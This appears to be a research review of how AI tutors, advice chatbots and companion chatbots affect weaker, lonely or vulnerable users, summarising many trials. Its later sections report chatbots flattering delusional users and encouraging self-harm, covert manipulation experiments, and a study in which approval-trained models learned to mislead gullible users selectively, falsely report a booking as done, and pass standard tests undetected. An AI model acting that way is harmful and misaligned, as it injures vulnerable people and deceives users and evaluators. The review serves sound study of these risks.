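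The algorithm estimates where each student starts, how fast they learn and how good they could become if they solved every problem. After each problem it updates these estimates, using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the conversation with the chatbot was. It then simulates many possible sequences of further problems, picks the one that should lead to the best performance, and sets the next problem at that sequence's starting difficulty.

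Students with the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, and students with prior Python skills gained 0.008. Students at less selective schools gained 0.173 SD, and those at more selective ones 0.039. Chung and colleagues suggest that this could help close educational gaps, but the evidence that gains differ between groups is weaker than it looks from these figures. The reported p-values imply that the difference in gains between beginners and experienced students, about 0.21 SD, has a margin of error of roughly 0.27 either way.

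Both groups solved the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, notes that students with the personalised order spent about three minutes longer on each. It also reports that the students had volunteered for an optional course that could help them get into university, and that many had highly educated parents. Some of the Python beginners may therefore have been very good students.

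In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions exam for postgraduate study. They analysed results from 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23. After a first test, each person spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors planned their lessons around the mistakes in the first test. In the mathematical part of the exam, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.9 percentage points more than the videos did (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.7), and human tutoring raised them by 6.3 points more.

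Northcutt and colleagues also divided the people who took the mathematical part into four groups by their first score. AI tutoring clearly beat the videos in the two lowest groups (p < 0.001 in both), but the result for the highest was inconclusive (p = 0.129). This doesn't show that weaker students gained more, because only 190 sessions used the videos, or about 24 for each of the four score groups in each of the exam's two parts. People in the top group also had less room to improve, since they had already got at least 18 of 27 questions right.

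The study paid people to take part and left out sessions in which they hardly engaged with the tutor. It is therefore a good test of what an hour of AI tutoring can do for a weak student who takes part properly, but it gives little evidence of how many would do so. People took the second test immediately afterwards, so the study can't show how much they remembered later.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared students by poverty instead of prior skill. Its four-week trials in English secondary schools covered biology, chemistry and physics. Teachers set some students a weekly activity of about 30 minutes on Medly, an AI tutoring platform that marks written answers and adjusts the difficulty. The other students revised the same topic however they liked. The Medly group scored 2.56 marks more out of 35 (0.33 SD).

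The effect differed by 0.57 marks between students whose families qualified for free school meals and the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.25 to 3.39. Harrison and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of a difference, but the interval is so wide that poorer students could have gained almost nothing or more than twice as much as the others. Also, 30.7% of students never took the final test, and more dropped out of the revision group than the Medly group. An audit would need a much larger sample to find a difference of a realistic size.

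### Better homework without more learning

These trials all tested students after the help had ended. Testing them while they were still using the tutor could have produced very different results, as a trial in Turkey shows. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises this trial, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school maths students.

Students who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice. Their exam scores were not detectably different from those of students who had never had AI.

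This makes the gap between students easy to misjudge. Suppose a weak student gets 40% of her homework right on her own and a strong one gets 80%. With a chatbot that gives them the answers, both might get 95%, and a teacher who sees only the homework would think the gap had closed. The old gap would return in the exam, or a wider one would appear if the weak student had relied on the chatbot more.

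How students use the chatbot also seems to matter. Fan cites trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but then lowered unaided performance by about 0.42 SD. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a smaller trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 SD. People who used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access.

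Students were not randomly assigned to ask for solutions or explanations, so part of this pattern may reflect differences between the students who ask for each. These results also don't show that weaker students ask for answers more often, or that the harm falls mainly on them.

### Weak in the subject or weak at self-regulation?

Most of these trials sort students by what they already know, which is only a stand-in for self-regulation. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) examines both prior knowledge and self-regulation.

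In a Berlin laboratory experiment, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study a chapter of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, one also had an AI tutor throughout, and one got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Everyone then took a test without the text or the tutor. On average, students with a tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than the text-only group. The researchers had expected students to do better if they read first, but those who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than the text-only group, compared with 0.13 SD for those who had to wait. The difference between the two tutor groups could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

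Students who had done worse on an earlier test seemed to gain more from the tutor (0.35 SD against 0.18). But so did students who said they rarely put off learning tasks (0.35 SD against 0.13 for procrastinators), and students who cared less about avoiding boredom during the experiment (0.50 SD against 0.02). Fischer and colleagues conclude that AI tutors work best for people who need help with the content but can keep themselves working.

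If this is right, the same tutor could narrow the gap between students who know a lot and students who know little, while widening the gap between students with good and bad study habits. A school that compared test scores only by prior achievement would notice only the narrowing.

The evidence for it is thin. Of the three differences, only the one about boredom passes a direct test. Fischer and colleagues examined five characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results only suggestive. Wanting not to be bored in a laboratory is a rather loose measure of self-regulation. The experimenters also supervised the 25-minute session and nobody could leave early, which probably removed much of the disadvantage procrastinators have at home.

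### Required use, supervision or design?

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some favoured strong students and others weak ones.

| Trial | Did students have to use it? | Who decided what each student worked on? | Who gained more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, first trial | Had to report mistakes | The system, from the student's mistakes | Weaker students, uncertain |
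| Dai and colleagues, second trial | No | The student, or partly the system | Stronger students, clearer when the student chose |
| Google | Yes, in lessons | The teacher, for the whole class | Stronger students |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Practice yes, tutor no | The software, from test scores | Only weaker students took part |
| Chung and colleagues | Yes, within a voluntary course | The system, from the student's work | Beginners, uncertain |
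| Northcutt and colleagues | Yes, in a paid session | The AI tutor, from the student's mistakes | Clear gains for weaker students in maths, unclear at the top |
| Harrison and colleagues | Set by the teacher | A set activity with adjustable difficulty | No clear difference by poverty |

Required use explains part of the split, because it gets weak students to the tutor. Weak students clearly fell further behind in two trials. In the physics trial they had to ask for help, but in Sierra Leone use was compulsory. Tennessee shows that a school can require practice without getting students to ask the tutor anything. In a small experiment with one class in the same district, Oreopoulos and Low tested the effects of an AI tutor and of requiring students to use it after mistakes. AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

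There is less direct evidence for supervision. It seems to make students practise more, and with ordinary practice software this can improve learning. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested closer support for the use of Khan Academy in 83 Indian schools and reported large learning gains in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. But in Sierra Leone the gap grew even though teachers supervised every lesson. Oreopoulos and Low also mention a study in American elementary schools where human tutors got students to use a reading platform more without raising their achievement. None of these trials randomly varied the supervision of students using an AI tutor and compared the effect on strong and weak students.

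Differences in tutor design fit the results best, especially whether something other than the student works out what that student should practise next. When it does, weak students avoid a step they are likely to fail, which is consistent with the effort explanation. Chung told The Hechinger Report that students usually don't know what they don't know. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, the teacher planned one lesson for the class, and each pair had to turn it into useful questions.

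The case that design matters is still only moderately strong. Only the Taipei course randomly varied who chose the next problem, and the difference it found between beginners and others could be due to chance. In the second physics trial, letting the system choose the help did nothing for the lowest third of students, perhaps because they still had to hand in a problem first. Hints are not necessarily better than answers for beginners either. In a semester-long trial of 329 students that Fan describes, students who got direct instructions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only reflection questions.

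A rival explanation is that "weak" means something different in each trial. The beginners in Taipei and the low scorers on the GRE were mostly capable readers who wanted to do well and lacked a particular skill. Some of the weakest students in Sierra Leone may have struggled to read what Gemini wrote. An AI tutor might most help people who are behind in the subject but have the reading skills, motivation and study habits to catch up, and do little for people who lack those too. This would also explain the Berlin results. If so, better problem selection alone would not have closed the gap in Sierra Leone, because the weakest students there would still have needed someone to help them read.

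## What do advice and companion chatbots do to lonely or distressed users?

Most of the weaker students and reluctant app users in the earlier trials just didn't benefit, but people who take personal problems to a chatbot, or talk to one for company, might end up lonelier or more distressed than they would have been without it. Several large experiments that randomly varied how people use chatbots found small average effects or none. Few researchers have compared lonely users with others, and their results don't clearly show that lonely users fare worse.

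### People follow the advice but feel no better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

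Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group (a difference of 0.09 on a score combining several well-being questionnaires). By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the trial shows that discussing a problem with it does no more for well-being than discussing hobbies, but it can't show how either conversation compares with none.

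People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's problems. People who act on advice may be more ready to change in general, just as heavy users of health apps may be.

Participants were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, whom bad advice would hurt most, 62% followed it. The researchers had a second model check every reply and replace harmful ones. Later review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of replies, which would have reached 22 participants without the filter. The results therefore describe GPT-4o with a safeguard that its ordinary users did not have.

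Since an average of zero can hide a few people who got much worse, Luettgau and colleagues also counted the participants whose scores on short depression and anxiety questionnaires worsened. The share was about 6% to 8% in every group. But the hobby group had only about 240 people, so the comparison has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. If discussing a problem had raised the share from 7% to 10%, the trial could easily have missed it. One of the two measures also leaves out people who were already above the threshold for likely illness at the start. Luettgau and colleagues warn against applying their findings to more vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot over long periods.

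### Two weeks without AI

Taking the chatbot away from people who already use it is a more direct test of harm. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and one day in the other.

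Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that went without AI for two weeks (p = 0.03), equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and wider well-being did not detectably change.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that using an assistant removes small reasons to talk to other people. Some participants reported asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. But only 7.7% of those who described how their social life had changed mentioned doing this, and 42% reported little or no change.

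The effect is small, and several features of the study could have inflated it. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who stayed off AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but such adjustments account only for measured differences. The lasting effect may also come partly from continued restraint, because the two-week group still reported using AI less at the follow-up, though the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

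The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not for those who used it more each day. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison between people who were lonely at the start and people who were not. If they had compared the lonelier half of the sample with the less lonely half, they could have reliably detected only a difference of nearly 0.2 SD or more, about twice the overall effect. They also accepted only people who would give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

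### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Most of the evidence about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, comes from surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it. They scored 0.48 points lower on the study's well-being scale than other users who used the service equally intensively (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70).

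Chatbots may make people lonelier, or lonely people may seek out chatbots. The second explanation alone could produce a large gap in loneliness between users and non-users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and 30% of them and 10% of everyone else start using a companion chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Of the 140 users, 60 (43%) are lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%). If the chatbot instead cured a quarter of its lonely users, 32% of users would still be lonely, about twice the rate among non-users, so a survey would make a helpful product look harmful.

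Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries with surveys over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, and people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more. This suggests that the influence runs both ways, but the first result relies on a single question about isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on the broader, more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

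Even when chatbot use comes before a rise in loneliness, it may not be the cause. A woman whose marriage ends in March might turn to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June, when her friends have stopped calling. The divorce would have caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness.

The same problem affects *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up of Character.AI users in which 439 of the original 1,182 people answered again after a year. In the second survey, those who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But time with other people was measured only in that survey, so greater chatbot use may have been a cause or a result of seeing friends less. The indirect links between earlier use and later well-being were also tiny, at about 0.02 to 0.03 SD.

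Random assignment rules out such explanations. It can take several forms, each of which answers a different question.

- Researchers can give a chatbot to some people and something else to others. This shows what it does to new users, who may not be the people who would have sought it out.
- They can take AI away from existing users, as Zhao and colleagues did. This shows what regular use does, but only for people who agree to stop.
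- They can give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves. This shows which design is better or worse, but not whether any of them is better than no chatbot.

### Short relief, little lasting change

Some experiments suggest that a chatbot can comfort people for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. According to the version published in 2026, the chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did.

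That result did not hold up over two weeks among 296 first-semester university students. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned them to text a fellow first-year student every day, chat with a supportive bot called Sam or write a short journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only texting another student reduced loneliness, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. Sam did no better than the journal, so the chatbot didn't harm these students, but those assigned to it missed the reduction in loneliness they could have had from texting a stranger.

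A month of daily use may explain why the comfort fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it either cold and formal or relationship-seeking, for instance by claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or British politics.

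The relationship-seeking models put people in a better mood after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, users' emotional health was the same as with the colder models (a difference of 0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). But users of the relationship-seeking models were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

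People who discussed emotional topics with the AI ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics with it. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. They did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

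Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who were growing dependent. In 23% of users, sadness at parting from the AI rose while their liking for it fell. The researchers estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. The pattern is based on a few weeks of ratings and isn't a diagnosis. Because the participants represented the general population, the trial provides little evidence about what would happen to people in a crisis.

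### Do lonely users fare worse?

The best-known claim that companion chatbots harm lonely users comes from the Character.AI survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions, and among people more willing to share sensitive information with the companions. The survey itself only partly supports the claim about sharing sensitive information, and it doesn't show that the link between using chatbots for companionship and low well-being is stronger for people with few ties.

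Zhang and colleagues found that the link between using a chatbot for companionship and low well-being was stronger among people who disclosed more (p = 0.002). This held only when they identified companionship users by the main reason people gave for using the service. When they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot instead, which put 51% of users in the companionship group, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.19). People in trouble also have more to confide. Distress was a topic in 61% of the high-disclosure conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%, and the chatbot is unlikely to have caused all of that.

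The survey found that people with few friends and relatives to rely on were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship. They also had much lower well-being, whether or not they used chatbots this way. People with few ties who use chatbots for companionship are therefore likely to be among the unhappiest users, even if companionship use is linked to the same drop in well-being in everyone. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the drop was bigger for people with few ties (p = 0.51), and their comparison of statistical models favoured no difference by about 6.5 to 1.

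People who used Character.AI more intensively, for whatever purpose, reported higher well-being on average. The estimates imply that this link was more than twice as strong for people with a small social network (one SD below average) as for people with a large one (one SD above). This could mean that intensive use helps isolated people more, but Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends. A single survey can't show which interpretation is right, and neither supports the claim that heavy use harms isolated people most.

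The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI makes it easier to compare people, because it used random assignment and measured how lonely and sociable participants were at the start. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

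The most widely reported finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so the loneliness may have come first. The finding that people who attach strongly to others, or who avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end has the same limitation. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether these people would have grown lonelier anyway.

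The random assignment did produce a few results about vulnerable users. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations reduced contact with other people among participants who already had little of it. This is one of at least 16 such comparisons, so a p-value of 0.02 would not be surprising by chance. The direction of the effect is also unclear. The estimate is negative, which Fang and colleagues interpret, in the case of emotional dependence, as a larger fall among people who started high. If the same interpretation applies here, the more sociable participants lost more contact.

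Other results were better for vulnerable users. Among people who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot, those who used its expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who typed (p < 0.0001), and personal conversations also reduced dependence compared with freely chosen topics. However, Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, when the chatbots could already have affected it.

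The student trial could have provided a cleaner test. Li told Crisis Now, a mental-health outlet, that the students completed a loneliness questionnaire before she assigned them to groups, so she could compare the effect on the loneliest students with the effect on the rest. The published summaries give only the average effect.

### Conversations with delusional users

Trials of ordinary people are likely to miss rare but serious harms. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot set off a serious crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial of 2,000 people would have an 82% chance of including no cases. At the same rate, there would be 80,000 cases among 800 million people, which is the estimate Luettgau and colleagues give for GPT-4o's users.

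Researchers therefore also study people who have already come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users. Some users believed that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made great discoveries in physics. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The researchers drew up 28 categories of behaviour and had another AI model label the messages. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

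Moore and colleagues found flattery and similar behaviour in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and 21% of messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. When users mentioned violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations also ran much longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could prolong conversations or result from long ones.

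These figures don't measure how often chatbots harm their users. Moore and colleagues found many of the 19 users through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others through journalists. They excluded chat logs that showed no signs of delusion, so all 19 users were delusional. Nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations and came to no harm. We also can't tell from the logs whether the chatbots caused the delusions, since some of these people might have become ill without them. The logs do show that chatbots have repeatedly encouraged dangerous beliefs, in some cases for thousands of messages.

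*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would reply in 677 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported such experiences. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of the original conversations. The test measures only what chatbots write, so it can't show how many users their replies would harm.

### Chatbots built for therapy

There is evidence that a chatbot can help the kind of distressed people critics of companion chatbots worry about. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot with American adults who had depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell significantly more among those who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list.

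A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment, and some of the benefit may come from attention and hope. Luettgau and colleagues used a stronger one, comparing advice with a friendly chat about hobbies. But their participants mostly brought everyday problems, and people with few symptoms have little room to improve. The two results are compatible if a chatbot helps when it treats an illness and adds little when it discusses ordinary worries, or if much of the benefit in the therapy trial came from having something to talk to.

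An average improvement among patients also doesn't show whether the most severely ill gained as much as the rest, or whether a few got worse. Moore and colleagues cite one study in which people struggled to tell a chatbot's replies from a therapist's and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. In another study, chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and encouraged delusional thinking. These findings are compatible because a reply that sounds warm to a healthy reader may be wrong for someone who is losing touch with reality and needs someone to disagree.

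## Are vulnerable people easier for AI to influence, and can a system learn to single them out?

Vulnerable people may be easier for AI to influence, in whatever direction, but the evidence is thin. The big persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 rarely include the people most at risk, and they mostly report averages. Where they do compare groups, the differences are usually too uncertain to interpret. There is clearer evidence that a model trained to win users' approval can learn which users reward harmful answers and give such answers only to them, though so far this evidence comes from simulated users.

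### Who moved most in the persuasion experiments

The most realistic experiment found hardly any effect to compare between more and less vulnerable people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 registered American voters use a chatbot platform they had built. After a month of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. One open conversation in which a chatbot argued the same case moved another group by 0.36 SD.

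The covert effect was larger among the platform's heaviest users and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, but most of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance. For example, people who trusted the platform moved by 0.060 SD and those who didn't by 0.021 SD. The p-value for that 0.039 SD difference is 0.38, which implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD either way. A comparison between two halves of the sample could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.1 SD or more, three times the overall effect.

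People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they did not move more. This counts against the explanation that heavy users moved more because they heard the argument more often. Heavy use is also a poor sign of vulnerability, since the heaviest users may include both lonely people and people who use AI a lot for work.

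*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine larger studies by Google DeepMind, but they compare countries. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly promoted one option, and the others read cards that favoured one option. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, they were more likely to put money towards the option they had chosen, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

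These comparisons pool the versions of the study within each country, so they don't show that AI had more effect on Indians. Indian participants may have been more willing to commit money regardless of what they saw. Testing this would require comparing the AI with the cards separately in each country. The researchers also asked participants about their financial literacy, AI literacy and attitudes to health, but their significance tests cover only countries and versions of the study.

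*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers personal traits. Its 233 participants imagined making a financial choice, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or handling an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each person discussed the options with a version of GPT-4o that was either neutral or secretly steering them towards a harmful one. In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with the manipulative version. For the neutral version, the results section gives 28% and the abstract gives 36%. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% with the manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one.

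In Sabour and colleagues' study, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03). Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more did too, but both links could be due to chance. The study measured many traits in two kinds of decision, so one p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. These traits were also linked to harmful choices in general. People often moved to a bad option even after talking to the neutral version of the AI, so someone with low self-esteem might choose badly whoever advises them.

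### Equally easy to move, with different amounts to lose

A study of investment advice allows a better comparison, and it does not find that weaker investors are easier to influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to decide how much to invest and then to choose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A was always cheaper for small investments and Fund B for large ones. Some participants could consult a chatbot with secret instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random.

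Without advice, 88% of the larger investors chose the right fund, compared with 28% of the smaller investors, who had lower financial literacy on average. Bad advice from the chatbot cut the share of correct choices by 39 percentage points among the larger investors and 12 points among the smaller ones. Good advice raised it by 7 points among the larger investors and 46 points among the smaller ones. On these figures, the smaller investors gained more from good advice and lost less from bad advice.

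But most people in both groups initially preferred Fund B, perhaps because it had the lower management fee. That preference was right for the larger investors and wrong for the smaller ones. The two groups look much more alike when compared by which fund they chose instead of whether they chose correctly.

| | Smaller investors (A is better) | Larger investors (B is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A without advice | 28% | 12% |
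| Chose A when the chatbot promoted A | 74% | 52% |
| Odds of choosing A multiplied by | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Chose B without advice | 72% | 88% |
| Chose B when the chatbot promoted B | 84% | 95% |
| Odds of choosing B multiplied by | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The chatbot was about equally persuasive with both groups. Bad advice did less damage to the smaller investors mainly because most of them were already choosing the wrong fund. Measuring only the damage would make them look harder to manipulate.

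The amount someone invests is a rough measure of skill, since a cautious expert might invest little. Still, the result differs from what Mrkva and colleagues found for harmful defaults, which influenced people with little financial knowledge more than others, even when the effect was measured in odds. One possible reason is that a preselected answer works best on people who have no view of the question, while a chatbot's arguments can also persuade people who think the problem through.

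Knowing about AI may not protect people either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested an AI assistant that argued against expert recommendations. People who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they did not trust it more.

### The people who are missing

Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was being treated for one. Greubel and colleagues dropped people who got the same comprehension question wrong twice. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters by email, and the 3,160 in the experiment had all kept up with at least some of the tasks or surveys in the first month. In Florida, where voter records include race, Black people are 12.4% of registered voters but were only 6.4% of the study's participants there.

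Most of these choices had good reasons. Sabour and colleagues wanted to avoid distressing people who were already ill, and people who don't understand the task add mostly noise. But poor health and trouble following complicated instructions are also among the most likely reasons someone would be easy to mislead, so the screening may have removed many of the people the question is about.

Nobody knows how the excluded people would have responded. Someone in a depressive episode might accept bad advice more readily, or might not act on any advice at all. An experiment that tried to talk people in crisis into harmful decisions could settle this, but no ethics board should approve it. Akbulut and colleagues used fictional supplements and small bonus payments because researchers can't justify causing real harm.

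### Manipulating often and manipulating well

Researchers could instead measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which puts nobody at risk. Akbulut and colleagues call this propensity, and they measured it separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

The model received two kinds of instructions. One told it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue its hidden goal. The other gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. Another language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first set of instructions and in 8.8% under the second.

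Instructing the model to manipulate people made little difference. Among those who started on the other side of the policy question, 49% switched to the model's side when it was told to manipulate and 46% when it wasn't, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. In the financial study, the manipulative instructions worked better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them.

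People were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations; for example, a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Sabour and colleagues also found that people made about as many harmful choices when the manipulative version of GPT-4o had only a hidden goal as when it was given a list of established psychological tactics as well. A model that rarely sounds manipulative can therefore still influence people strongly. Warm agreement may be enough to sway a user who is hoping for encouragement to do something harmful.

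### How a model learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' approval. Companies have good reasons to do this, because a thumbs up is free to collect while professional raters must be paid, and a model that pleases its users keeps them coming back.

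The experiment repeated a cycle.

1. Llama 3 8B replied to simulated users. In one setting it played a therapist, and the user described a strong temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing.
2. A second language model played the user and judged the reply, which produced the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
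4. The updated model talked to new simulated users, and the cycle began again.

The model had already been through safety training and behaved well at first in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues first made every user approve of encouragement, and within a few training cycles the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, where it booked tickets with a faulty tool, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they gave poor ratings when it reported the error.

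Few real people would approve of a therapist recommending drugs, so the researchers then gave most of the therapy users background descriptions implying that they were independent and made their own decisions. These users approved of honest advice. The descriptions of the rest implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and they approved of encouragement. Even when this second group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading when the group was smaller still.

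An invented example shows why training can lead a model to single people out. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of honest advice. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and responds accordingly gets all 1,000. So if anything in the conversation identifies the 20, training will tend to make the model use it, even though nobody has asked it to look for gullible people.

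The model singles out these users based on which answers they reward. They need not be poor, ill or badly educated, and could include someone with excellent self-regulation who likes being agreed with. In the experiment, these users were also the vulnerable ones because the researchers wrote the descriptions that way. In real life, the overlap would depend on how often vulnerable people reward answers that are bad for them.

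### Why tests on average users miss it

A model like this looks almost normal in testing. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the scores often did not change even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% had, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

The tests miss the behaviour because their questions are general and contain no sign that the person asking rewards bad advice. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but ordinary training created this one by accident.

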